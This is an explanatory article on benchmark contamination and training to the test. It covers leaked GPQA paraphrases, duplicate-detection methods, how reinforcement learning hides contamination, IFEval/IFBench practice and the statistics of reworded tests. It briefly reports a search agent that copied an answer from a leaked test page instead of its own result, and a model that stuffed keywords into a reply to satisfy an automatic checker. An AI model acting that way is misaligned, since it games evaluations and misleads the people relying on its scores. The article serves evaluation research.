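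The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of approved splits and searches its training data for word sequences from the tests. The list would have prevented this incident, but the search might well have missed it because the questions in QA-base were paraphrases and translations.

Contamination can't explain the whole 11-point rise. In the same phase, the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and the labelling error affected neither of these. This phase used higher-quality data with more reasoning and instruction material, so the GPQA score would probably have risen anyway.

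The comparison with Nemotron suggests that contamination raised Soofi S's GPQA score. Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1.1 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and it was 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a 9.6-point lead is only about two standard errors, and some of it may be luck. To measure the effect properly, the consortium would have to repeat the second phase without the GPQA questions.

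Nicolas Flores-Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, which took part in the project, argues that the incident shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. He has an interest in saying so, but he is right. If the data had been secret, they would have seen only an unsurprising score of 43.4%. The developers had watched the score rise and suspected nothing. The companies with the strongest models keep their training data secret, so the lack of similar discoveries about them is very weak evidence that their data is clean.

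### Duplicates in meaning

Soofi S's training data included paraphrases of test questions by mistake, but training data can also contain a paraphrase because someone independently wrote the same problem in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's public training data for such cases. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

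The team turned every test item and training passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, they took passages from the closest 0.1% in each of five datasets, up to 100 per dataset. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether each passage posed the same problem, and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the matches. For the other two tests, the team inspected the closest passages by hand.

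| Test | What the search found |
|---|---|
| MBPP | duplicates in meaning for every item |
| CodeForces | duplicates in meaning for 76% of items |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies of at least 49.5% of items, and a few duplicates in meaning |
| MuSR | none |

The team counts a passage as a duplicate if learning to solve its problem is enough to solve the test item, even when the passage's problem is more general. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is someone's code for doing that. Programmers learn this in their first course, so any large collection of code will contain it. When models train on duplicates like this, a high MBPP score is poor evidence that they can solve new kinds of problem, even though nobody leaked the test.

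The figure for CodeForces is less certain than the one for MBPP. An item counts as duplicated if even one of its many candidate passages matches, so even a low error rate by the judge can inflate the figure. In the team's check, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, an item compared with 100 unrelated passages would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false match. The second model should have removed many false matches. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest passages were duplicates, far more than a 5.5% error rate could explain.

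The result for MuSR is reassuring, but only for Olmo 3. The closest matches to MuSR had a similarity of about 0.4, while duplicates of the programming tests became common only above 0.8. The search left out 99% of the pretraining data, and if a company keeps its model's training data secret, nobody outside the company can repeat the search for that model.

#### Training on duplicates of MuSR

Since there were no MuSR duplicates to study, Spiesberger's team made some. They used 250 items, apparently the murder mysteries, and split them into two halves. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3, that is, trained the finished model further, on one half only. Some versions of the model got exact copies of the items, and others got new stories built from altered versions of the same reasoning trees. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote solutions for the model to learn from. These are the results in percent, along with scores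 on True Detective, a different set of mysteries:

| Training material | Half used for training | Other half | True Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Most heavily altered stories | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Closest passages in Olmo 3's data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |

The model improved by more than 20 points on mysteries it had never seen, as much as it did on the ones in its training data. Memorised answers can't account for the gain on unseen mysteries. The model more likely learned the unstated rule behind MuSR's mysteries, which had also helped GPT-4 when the prompt explained it.

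Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same test but not to related tests. Their evidence that it doesn't extend to related tests is thin. Guessing earns about 24% on True Detective, so the test was nearly impossible for Olmo 3 from the start, and a modest improvement at solving mysteries might not have raised its score. The last row of the table is also a weak comparison, because Olmo 3's data contains nothing much like MuSR, so even the closest passages were probably not mysteries of this kind.

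In another experiment, the team tested a level of duplication they consider realistic. They estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, and they applied this rate to 125 MuSR items by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

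A 5% share of the training data is realistic for simple Python exercises, but the team's own search found no MuSR duplicates. A developer whose training data was 5% MuSR-style stories would be unlikely to have included them by accident.

The effect also differed between tests. Exact copies of half of MBPP raised the score on that half from 46.4% to 63.0% but barely changed the score on the other half, which looks more like memorisation. Duplicates in meaning raised the scores on both halves by seven to nine points and the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so they apparently taught the model some programming. On ZebraLogic, duplicates in meaning had almost no effect, except that one kind lowered the score by more than eight points.

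### How much does contamination raise a score?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured how training on test questions affects scores on GPQA and five tests of mostly mathematical problems. They trained reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, on half of each test's questions, with solutions written by a stronger model. After seven passes through those questions, one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, averaged 60.1% on the six tests, up from 48.4%.

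That is a large gain for very little extra training. The average is not very exact, because two of the tests have only 30 questions each and count as much as GPQA. These are the scores of five models in percent:

| Model | Six tests, without test questions | Six tests, with | GPQA, without | GPQA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 | 47.2 | 40.3 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.3 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 42.8 |
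| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 50.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5 | 47.3 | 41.7 | 47.6 |

The first two models learned to reason from data with or without test questions. The other three could already reason, and the table compares them before and after extra training on test questions alone.

The gains on GPQA range from two to nine points. None of the models can have memorised all the answers it was given, because a model that had memorised half of the answers and got 40% of the other questions right would score 70%, and the best of these scored 53%. The stage of training also made a difference. When the test questions appeared only in a short run of reinforcement learning, where Qwen2.5 had to find the answers itself, it averaged 39.7%, compared with 40.5% when it was trained without them.

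Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, pretrained dozens of small models from scratch on web text plus zero to 3,162 copies of the MATH test with its solutions. Up to ten copies had little effect on MATH scores. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached their ceiling with the most copies.

A hundred copies is a lot for models this small. The largest had 344 million parameters and was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens. The MATH test has 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. When the team trained models for longer on fresh text, the contamination had less effect. A few copies among the trillions of tokens in a modern training run might therefore have little effect, although larger models also gained more from the same number of copies.

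The small models had memorised the text. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model solved at most 0.04% of them, however many copies it had trained on. With 1,000 copies, switching from always taking the most probable token to ordinary random sampling cut the score by a factor of 40, since one unusual token is enough to stop the model from reproducing a memorised solution.

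Schaeffer's models were far too weak to solve competition mathematics, so they could score only from memory. This explains the apparent conflict with the MuSR experiment, in which training on some items helped with others. Olmo 3 could already follow a story and needed only to learn what the puzzles required. The leading models of 2026 are much more like Olmo 3 in this respect, so training on leaked items may also help them with the rest of the test.

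### Detecting contamination from the outside

When the training data is secret, researchers have to look for traces of it in the model. Most methods assume that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. To test a method, researchers train a model on half of a benchmark and check whether the method can tell the halves apart. They measure success by the AUROC, which is the probability that the method rates a random item from the training half as more likely to have been trained on than a random item from the other half, and is 50% for random guessing.

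Wang and colleagues tried ten methods. Several worked fairly well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct right after it had trained on the test questions. The team then gave it some reinforcement learning on clean problems. These are the average results for three of the methods, in percent:

| Method | Before reinforcement learning | After 64 steps | After 156 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1 | 80.1 | 71.8 |
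| Loss | 75.5 | 61.3 | 50.8 |
| Min-K% | 75.0 | 61.3 | 50.9 |

Loss uses the average probability of the tokens, Min-K% uses only the least probable ones, and LiRA compares the model with a second model. After 156 steps, which is short by industry standards, Loss and Min-K% did no better than chance. After a short run on clean problems, the model still averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, five points above the model that had never trained on them, so it had retained what it learned from the test.

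The team traced the effect to clipping, a common rule that limits how far a single training step can change the probability of a token. The probabilities for the two halves grew more alike with clipping, while Loss stayed at 73% without it. Most developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning, often with a similar rule, so they could hide contamination unintentionally.

Detection was even harder when a finished reasoning model was trained on the test questions as its last step. Nearly all the methods then scored close to 50%, and even LiRA averaged only 59%. The training raised the model's confidence on the unseen half of the questions about as much as on the half it trained on. Methods that compare the halves need a difference between them, and there is none when what the model learns from one half carries over to the other, as it did with MuSR.

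#### Detection through examples in the prompt

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, ask a question about the whole test instead of about single items. Their method, CoDeC, has two steps:

1. Measure the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an item.
2. Put another item from the same test in front of it and measure again.

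If the test is new to the model, the extra item shows what such questions look like, and the probabilities usually go up. If the model has memorised the test, the extra item adds nothing new and can disrupt the model's recall, so the probabilities often go down. The contamination score is the share of items for which the probabilities go down. If they went down on 160 of the 198 Diamond questions, the score would be 81%. The researchers treat anything above 80% as a warning sign.

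CoDeC was tested on 13 models with public training data, using datasets known to be in that data and others that appeared later. It almost always gave the training datasets higher scores than the unseen ones. Its AUC, the same measure as AUROC but applied to whole datasets, was 99.9%, compared with 76% for loss and 79% for Min-K%.

A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a model has trained on the test. After Zawalski's team fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, it also got a high contamination score on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore cannot distinguish training on the test from training on a lot of very similar questions. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because many of the known training datasets, such as scientific papers, were large parts of the training data, whereas the GPQA paraphrases were a tiny part of Soofi S's. Wang's team did not include CoDeC among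 the ten methods they tested, so their experiment does not show how well it works after reinforcement learning.

The team also ran CoDeC on more than 40 recent models and widely used benchmarks. Most scores were well below the warning level, and the largest models generally had the lowest. A few models stood out on particular benchmarks. CoDeC needs the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt, so outsiders can rarely use it on models that companies offer only online.

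#### Answering from damaged questions

Song's team tried a method that needs only a model's answers. In the control condition, one copy of the model relays a question as faithfully as it can to a second copy, which answers it. In the test condition, several copies each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant details, and a final copy answers from their combined notes. The damaged versions should not lead to better answers than the faithful one. With several models they did, and Song's team suggests that the fragments triggered recall of memorized test material.

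A more ordinary explanation is that several rewritten versions of a question may together be clearer than one, or may get the model to reason for longer. The researchers assume that this effect is small. They also used only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to five points.

None of these methods can prove that a model has not seen the test questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, kinds of access to the model and stages of training.

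### Finding the answers during the test

Han's team studied what happens when a model can search the web while it takes a test. In May and June 2025 they ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on GPQA and two other tests and recorded every page the agents retrieved. On one of the other tests, Humanity's Last Exam, an agent worked out an answer, found a copy of the test with a different answer, and gave the copy's answer instead.

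On GPQA, the agents retrieved a suspicious page for 1.9% to 4.2% of the questions. The team counted a page as suspicious if its address contained both "huggingface" and "gpqa". This rule misses copies on other sites and may include pages that do not show the question.

The effect on GPQA scores was small. The agents were no more accurate on the affected questions than on the others, but the affected questions may have been harder to begin with, so the team asked them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions then fell by about 15 points across the three tests, and on GPQA the strongest agent did worse too. But if 4.2% of the questions are affected and accuracy on those rises by 15 points, the total score rises by only 0.6 points, or about one question on Diamond. The agents' GPQA scores hardly changed even when the team switched off web search.

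The team also tried search tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face. The team suspected that these tools could not read the site's dataset previews, so the result may not hold for newer tools.

Testers can block the sites that host a test, but they can't block every forum or paper that quotes it. Han and colleagues therefore also recommend that developers publish complete records of what their agents did, so that outsiders can check for copied answers, and they have published their own. But such records can contain the test questions, and publishing them then puts more copies on the web, where crawlers may collect them.

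## Can a model be trained for a test without seeing its questions?

A developer can train a model for IFEval without using any of the test's 541 prompts. The test has only 25 types of instruction, and both the list of types and the program that checks replies are public. The developer can therefore write any number of new prompts of the same types and use the program to mark the model's replies. A search of the training data for leaked test prompts would find nothing, because none of the new prompts comes from the test.

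Some developers openly train models for a test without using its questions. Nvidia's technical report on its model Nemotron-4 340B mentions training prompts that combine artificial requests with IFEval's instruction types, as *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### The training loop

Pyatkin's team, most of whom work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published their own version of the method. It is a form of reinforcement learning and works like this:

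1. Take a request from an ordinary training set, such as "explain how tides work".
2. Add up to five or six random instructions, such as "use at least 120 words" and "do not use commas". A list of known conflicts rules out impossible combinations.
3. Have the model write 16 replies to the prompt.
4. Run the checking program on each reply and give points for every instruction that the reply follows.
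5. Adjust the model so that replies with more points than the average of the 16 become more probable and those with fewer become less probable.

Suppose the tides prompt has two instructions worth one point each. Four replies follow both, eight follow one and four follow neither, so the average is one point. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like the four that scored two points and less likely to write replies like the four that scored zero. If all 16 replies had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

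The loop needs no human graders or model answers. The team made 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most of their experiments, and a typical run took about a day on eight processors. Doing the same for GPQA would cost more because its questions need experts.

Several experiments show how closely the training has to match the test. In one, researchers trained a model on the same types of instruction as IFEval but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test uses 1 to 20. The model did worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

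The team also left whole groups of instructions out of training. The IFEval score fell most without those about length or keywords, and changed little without those about capital letters or format. The starting model already followed 94% of the format instructions but only 69% of the length instructions, so it had much less to learn about format. The small changes could also mean that practice on some types of instruction helps with others.

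### IFBench

In July 2025 Pyatkin's team released IFBench, which uses 58 new types of instruction to test whether models can follow instructions they have not practised. The team collected some of the ideas from people who use language models and wrote others themselves, keeping only those that a short program could check. One instruction requires two statements for every question, and another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The team added these instructions to unpublished requests from chatbot users, and human annotators checked that each request and instruction made sense together. The finished test has 300 prompts.

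Models did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval. Some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. "Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following", the paper that introduced IFBench, concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 types of instruction.

A lower score on IFBench than on IFEval does not by itself show that a model was trained for IFEval. The IFBench team deliberately included difficult instructions, and counting statements and questions for IFBench is harder than avoiding commas for IFEval. A model that had never practised for either test would probably also do worse on IFBench.

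The training experiments are better evidence, because they compare the same model before and after. The team wrote another 29 types of instruction for training, separate from the 58 in the test, and trained models on these together with IFEval's 25. These are the results in percent:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
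| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 (instruction-tuned) | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |

All three instruction-tuned models gained more points on IFBench than on IFEval, so they had learned something that carried over to new instructions. Tülu improved most where it had been weakest, on instructions about word choice, such as which letter each word starts with. Its score on these rose from 7% to 48%.

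The team also varied how many of IFEval's instruction types they mixed in with the 29 new ones, from five to all 25. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were included. Training on IFEval's own types therefore helps mainly with IFEval, and the variety of the new types probably accounts for much of the gain on IFBench.

The two base models scored lower on IFEval than the trained Tülu but about nine points higher on IFBench. They had learned to reason before answering, which may help more with an unfamiliar instruction than with one the model has practised thousands of times. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% when it was given the request and the instruction together, but 71.7% when it was given an ordinary answer to rewrite so that it followed the instruction. The same change lowered the score of the model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B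 base by about six points.

#### The cost to the answers

The training made Tülu's answers worse in other ways. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. MMLU fell by about two points and GSM8K by one, while BBH barely changed (68.7 before, 68.9 after). When the team had GPT-4.1 rate replies to IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the added instructions, the replies from before the training received higher ratings.

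One prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also asks for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The trained model wrote the five keywords in bold, over and over, and never mentioned flowers. IFEval's marking cannot penalize this, so training that bases rewards on the same kind of program does not discourage it.

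Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a second model that rates the quality of each reply. A reply that followed the instructions gained an extra point if its rating was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, and IFEval still reached 86.1. But the IFBench score was only 30, less than five points above the starting model, and a difference that small could be due to chance on 300 prompts. The run may have been shorter than the others, which could explain part of the shortfall. A developer who looked only at IFEval and AlpacaEval would still think the fix had worked well and would miss that most of the gain on new instructions had been lost.

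### IFBench scores in 2026

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked xAI's Grok 4.3 at medium effort first, with 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 both scored 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt.

The ranking has little to do with general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026) reported scores of 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 54% to 59% for three Claude models. The gap of about 20 points is far too large to be chance, yet one of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

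Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that companies focus mostly on coding and tool use, and that this work rarely improves how well models follow precise instructions. If so, a model's IFBench score depends heavily on whether its company trained it specifically for this skill. Claude may also give more weight to the request than to an awkward instruction. If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, a usable recipe can hardly avoid repeating words, so it would lose marks.

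Jackson also noted that IFBench had lasted longer than most tests in the index, which saturate within about six months. Artificial Analysis has since dropped IFBench from the index but still runs it, according to the benchmark catalogue site LabIndex.

IFBench's 58 types of instruction and the programs that check them are also public, so developers can train models on them as they did with IFEval's. Scores on IFBench have improved since its release, which could reflect better general skill, practice on those 58 types, or both.

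### Inverse IFEval

Models can also overfit to the habits that instruction tuning teaches, such as writing neat lists and spelling correctly. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Chinese company ByteDance, tested this with 1,012 items they wrote to go against those habits, half in Chinese and half in English. The items are of eight types, and the preprint (2025) gives an example of each. In one, the model must explain in three sentences why we stop at red lights, with one typing error in the first, two in the second and three in the third. In another, it must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.

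OpenAI's o3 did best, with about 76% in both languages. The ranking of 13 models changed a good deal from IFEval:

| Model | Place on IFEval | Place on Inverse IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 10 | 8 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking | 12 | 6 |

(The paper's text puts the Qwen Instruct model 15th, but the chart that compares the two tests has only 13 places.)

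Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on conventional answers makes it harder for models to give any other kind, and that reasoning first helps. The scores of the two Qwen models are consistent with this. The Thinking version, which reasons before it answers, scored 54% in English and 71% in Chinese, while the Instruct version scored 40% and 43%. But getting exactly five questions right also takes some planning, so the Instruct version may have scored lower because it lacked room to plan rather than because of its training.

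GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, but it still fell five places. Its main weakness was on questions that asked for deliberately wrong answers, where it scored 33% in English and 14% in Chinese. If it had scored 80% on that type, its English total would have been about 73% instead of 65%.

Some items hardly test whether a model follows instructions. In one, the model has to work out how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good reply would say that no option is correct, although the prompt doesn't tell the model to check for this. On items like this one, the Qwen Thinking model scored 6% in English, compared with 35% for the Instruct model.

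A language model marked the replies. Its agreement with human experts rose from 88% to 98% after the team chose the best marking model and prompt for each type of item. The 98% may be slightly too high if the team used the same examples to make those choices and to measure agreement. Doubao, the model that rose furthest, is ByteDance's own. That doesn't mean the team favoured it, but it would be good to have an outside group repeat the test.

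The changes in rank show that a high IFEval score is weak evidence of how well a model follows instructions that its training discouraged. They don't show that anyone trained for IFEval, since a model that had never practised its 25 types of instruction could still struggle to misspell words on purpose.

### Small models with very high scores

In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, listed LFM3-1.7B second of 151 models on IFEval, with 96.66%. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and runs on a phone. K-EXAONE 2.0, from the Korean company LG, has 750 billion parameters and scored 92.4%.

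Some of that lead may come from the marking. LFM3's developer, the US company Liquid AI, reported an earlier model's IFEval result as the average of all four strict and loose scores, according to that model's page on Ollama, a service for running models. Sarvam-105B, in third place, has a prompt-level strict score of 96.5%, and that score is usually the lowest of the four. If Liquid AI reported the average again for LFM3, Sarvam-105B's result is probably better.

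If LFM3 had merely practised the 25 types, it should do badly on IFBench. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) gives both scores for LFM3 and five other small models, in percent:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | IFEval | IFBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 | 96.7 | 73.0 | 63.4 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 | 95.4 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 | 92.5 | 38.2 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 | 92.1 | 48.8 | 80.4 |
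| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 90.0 | 44.6 | 57.9 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 | 87.8 | 62.1 | 65.2 |

LFM3 also has the highest IFBench score, 24 points above Qwen3.5-9B, so its IFEval score can't come only from practice on IFEval's instruction types. Qwen3.5-4B looks more like a case of overfitting, since it scores almost five points above MiniCPM5-2B on IFEval but 24 points below it on IFBench. IFBench is equally hard for both models, so its difficulty can't explain why their order reverses. But Qwen3.5-4B may be better at IFEval's kind of instruction for some other reason, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

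These figures come from Liquid AI, which is comparing a model it sells with rival models. Its IFEval figure for MiniCPM5-2B, 87.8%, is easy to check and is close to the 86.7% that MiniCPM5-2B's developer reports.

A model for phones scores about 14 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on IFBench, but this doesn't show that it is the more capable assistant. More likely, even a small model can learn this skill well if its developer concentrates on it. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* reports that one model from Liquid AI's previous generation also improved, from 26.0% to 56.5% on IFBench and from 79.4% to 91.8% on IFEval. Liquid AI credits reasoning, more pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning. A buyer would need to know whether the prompts for the reinforcement learning used IFEval's or IFBench's instruction types, but the company doesn't say.

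Liquid AI trained a model with only 350 million parameters for IFStruct, the company's own test of structured output. The training raised the model's score from 21.1% to 44.9%, according to a Hugging Face staff member's note, *Add IFStruct v1.0 evaluation result for LiquidAI/LFM2.5-350M*.

### BBH and MuSR

Many of BBH's tasks would suit the same loop. A short program can generate and solve millions of true-or-false expressions or puzzles in which people swap balls. It could not do this for sarcasm or causal judgement, where the answer depends on what people think. Training for IFEval did not change Tülu's BBH score, so a developer who wanted to raise both scores would need separate practice material for BBH.

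MuSR would be even easier to train for in one respect, because the MuSR paper describes how to generate new stories. Generating them takes more computation, since a language model has to write each one. Spiesberger's team measured a gain of about 20 points on unseen MuSR items, which shows that such practice would work. It is unclear whether any developer has used it to raise a published BBH or MuSR score.

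### Tuning and merging for a leaderboard

A developer can also fit a model to a test by making many versions of the model and choosing among them. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, many entries were community models made by fine-tuning an earlier entry or merging several. In the simplest kind of merge, each parameter of the new model is an average of the corresponding parameters in two models with a common ancestor. If one of the two is good at mathematics and the other at following instructions, the merged model may be fairly good at both. A merge takes minutes and needs no training data.

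Suppose someone makes 50 equally good merges, and chance moves each one's average score by about one point. The top score will be about two points too high, and the maker will submit that merge. If the maker then merges the highest scorers and tests again on the same items, each round selects for whatever happens to suit those items. The test can shape the model in this way even though no test question enters the training data. Readers can't tell from the leaderboard how much of a lead came from this, because it doesn't list the versions that people tried privately and discarded.

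Merging is a normal technique, though, that companies use too. Liquid AI's model card for *LFM2 700M* lists "iterative model merging" among its training steps, along with fine-tuning on data that was half "downstream tasks". The card doesn't identify those tasks as benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that Liquid AI fitted the model to a test.

### When is practice legitimate?

The obvious defence of training for IFEval is that people want models to follow such instructions. A journalist with a 300-word limit doesn't care whether the model learned to count words from Liquid AI's training prompts or some other way. If practice has taught a model a useful skill, its higher score correctly reflects what it can do.

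The defence works for the 25 types if the answers stay good, but not when a company presents the score as evidence that its model follows instructions in general, because a customer's next instruction may not be on the list. The defence doesn't cover the flower shop reply even on the listed types, because 972 words of "shoulder" and "interview" are useless to a customer.

To separate learning from overfitting, a developer could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one is also trained on IFEval's types of instruction. Both copies would take IFEval and a private test with new types of instruction, chosen so that models without the extra training score equally well on both tests. If the extra training raises the IFEval score by 15 points and the private score by 14, the model has learned a general skill, but if the private score rises by only one point, nearly all the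 gain is overfitting. The developer would also have to check that people still like the answers. IFEval++ can't replace the private test, because its variants stay close to the original prompts.

Pyatkin's experiments come close to this, but the new types in IFBench were harder than the old ones, and every reported run also included other practice. Outsiders can't run the experiment on a finished model like LFM3-1.7B, but they can write a few dozen new types of instruction, keep them private and use them to compare LFM3 with models that have similar IFBench scores. If LFM3 scores well below those models, practice on IFBench's own types probably contributed a lot to its 73%.

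## Does a drop after rewording show that a model was trained on the test?

When a model's score falls on reworded questions, people often conclude that its developer trained it on the test. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The new wording has the same meaning and the same correct answer.
2. The model scores lower on it.
3. A model with the ability that the test measures would score equally well on both wordings.
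4. So the model had learned the original wording, which means that the test was in its training data.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* reports that two small models scored lower on science questions after they were paraphrased. The paper suggests that the models' original scores may have come partly from memory, but it cautions that the results depend on the answer format and on which model wrote the paraphrases.

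Even if the other steps in the argument are right, a drop after rewording does not show that a model was trained on the test. The people who write a benchmark often share a style, and a model can learn that style from practice questions or similar problems elsewhere. It may then do worse when the style changes, even if it never saw any test items.

### Harder questions, sensitive models and lucky answers

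A language model usually rewords the questions, and if its versions are faulty or harder, even a model that had never seen the test would score lower on them. All 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested on GSM8K had similar losses, which fits this explanation. The losses would also fit contamination if all 13 had trained on GSM8K, which is possible because people have copied the test so widely.

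The assumption that a capable model's score would not drop after rewording is also doubtful. Even people with all the skills a question requires sometimes get it wrong, and Jo and Wilson describe statistical models of exams that include the chance of this as a "slip probability". They argue that language models also make errors that depend systematically on the wording, which exam theories built for people don't account for. If a model solves a problem in nine wordings out of ten, whether it "has the ability" depends on how ability is defined, and we can't infer anything about its training data from its failure on the tenth.

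Ordinary sensitivity to wording should produce gains as well as losses. On 12.7% of GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5's result for the original wording differed from its most common result across wordings, and its score was 1.5 points higher when the most common results were used. So about 7% of the problems went from wrong to right and about 6% from right to wrong. A memorised wording could explain the losses but not the gains. Faghih and colleagues warn that apparent signs of contamination may partly be this sensitivity.

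Lucky guesses can also be mistaken for memorized answers. Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions with four options each, reliably answers 120 correctly and guesses on the other 80. It gets 20 of the guesses right and scores 140. If it guesses afresh on the reworded questions, it will again score about 140, because it will miss 15 of the 20 it first guessed right and get 15 of the 60 it first guessed wrong. Someone who checked only the 140 questions it first got right would report that rewording made it miss 11% of them.

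Thakur and colleagues calculate their loss rates for each type of change this way. Only one of their three tests is multiple-choice, but a problem that a model solves half the time has the same effect on the loss rate as a guess.

The total score can also drop after rewording because of luck. If the developer tried many versions of the model and picked the one that scored highest on the original test, the part of its lead that came from luck may disappear with the new wording.

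### The arithmetic of passing every version

Some of the most dramatic drops come from studies that count an item only if the model passes every version of it.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original IFEval prompts but passed all ten versions of only 78.4% of the items in IFEval++. Here are four imaginary models that each pass 95.9% of the prompts in every version, so none of them does worse on the new wordings:

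| How the failures are distributed | Items passed in all ten versions |
|---|---|
| Never more than one failure per item | 59% |
| Same chance of failure on every prompt, independently | 66% |
| No failures on three quarters of the items; on the rest, each version fails 16.4% of the time | 79% |
| All on the same items | 95.9% |

The 66% is 0.959 raised to the tenth power. GPT-5's 78.4% is higher than that and close to the figure in the third row, so the drop alone does not show that its average accuracy was lower on the new versions.

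Clustering raises the figure because an item needs only one failure to be lost. Once a model has failed one version, further failures on the same item cost nothing. If the model passes each version of item i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other versions, then

expected share of items passed in all k versions = average of pᵢᵏ ≥ (average of pᵢ)ᵏ

The two sides are equal only if every item is equally hard for the model, which is never quite true of a real test.

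In the most quoted result from IFEval++, Qwen3-0.6B falls from 58.0% to 22.2%. A model with an independent 58% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten versions of only 0.4% of the items.

GPT-5's two scores are consistent with any average from 78.4% to 98.1% on the nine new versions. The average would be 78.4% if GPT-5 failed all nine new versions of every item on which it failed at least one version. It would be 98.1% if GPT-5 failed only one of the ten versions, counting the original, of each of those items.

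Other figures from Dong and colleagues narrow the range. GPT-5 passed both the original and the new version of 93.3% of items when the new version was a rephrasing, 93.0% when it added a request, and 93.7% when it changed the task or constraint. Its score on each type of new version alone must be at least as high, so it lost at most about three points.

Studies could avoid the confusion by publishing the average score for each version next to the score for all versions. They could also run the original prompt ten times with random sampling and count the items that the model passes every time. If the model passed 80% of items every time, a score of 78% over ten different wordings would need little further explanation.

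### When a contaminated model passes

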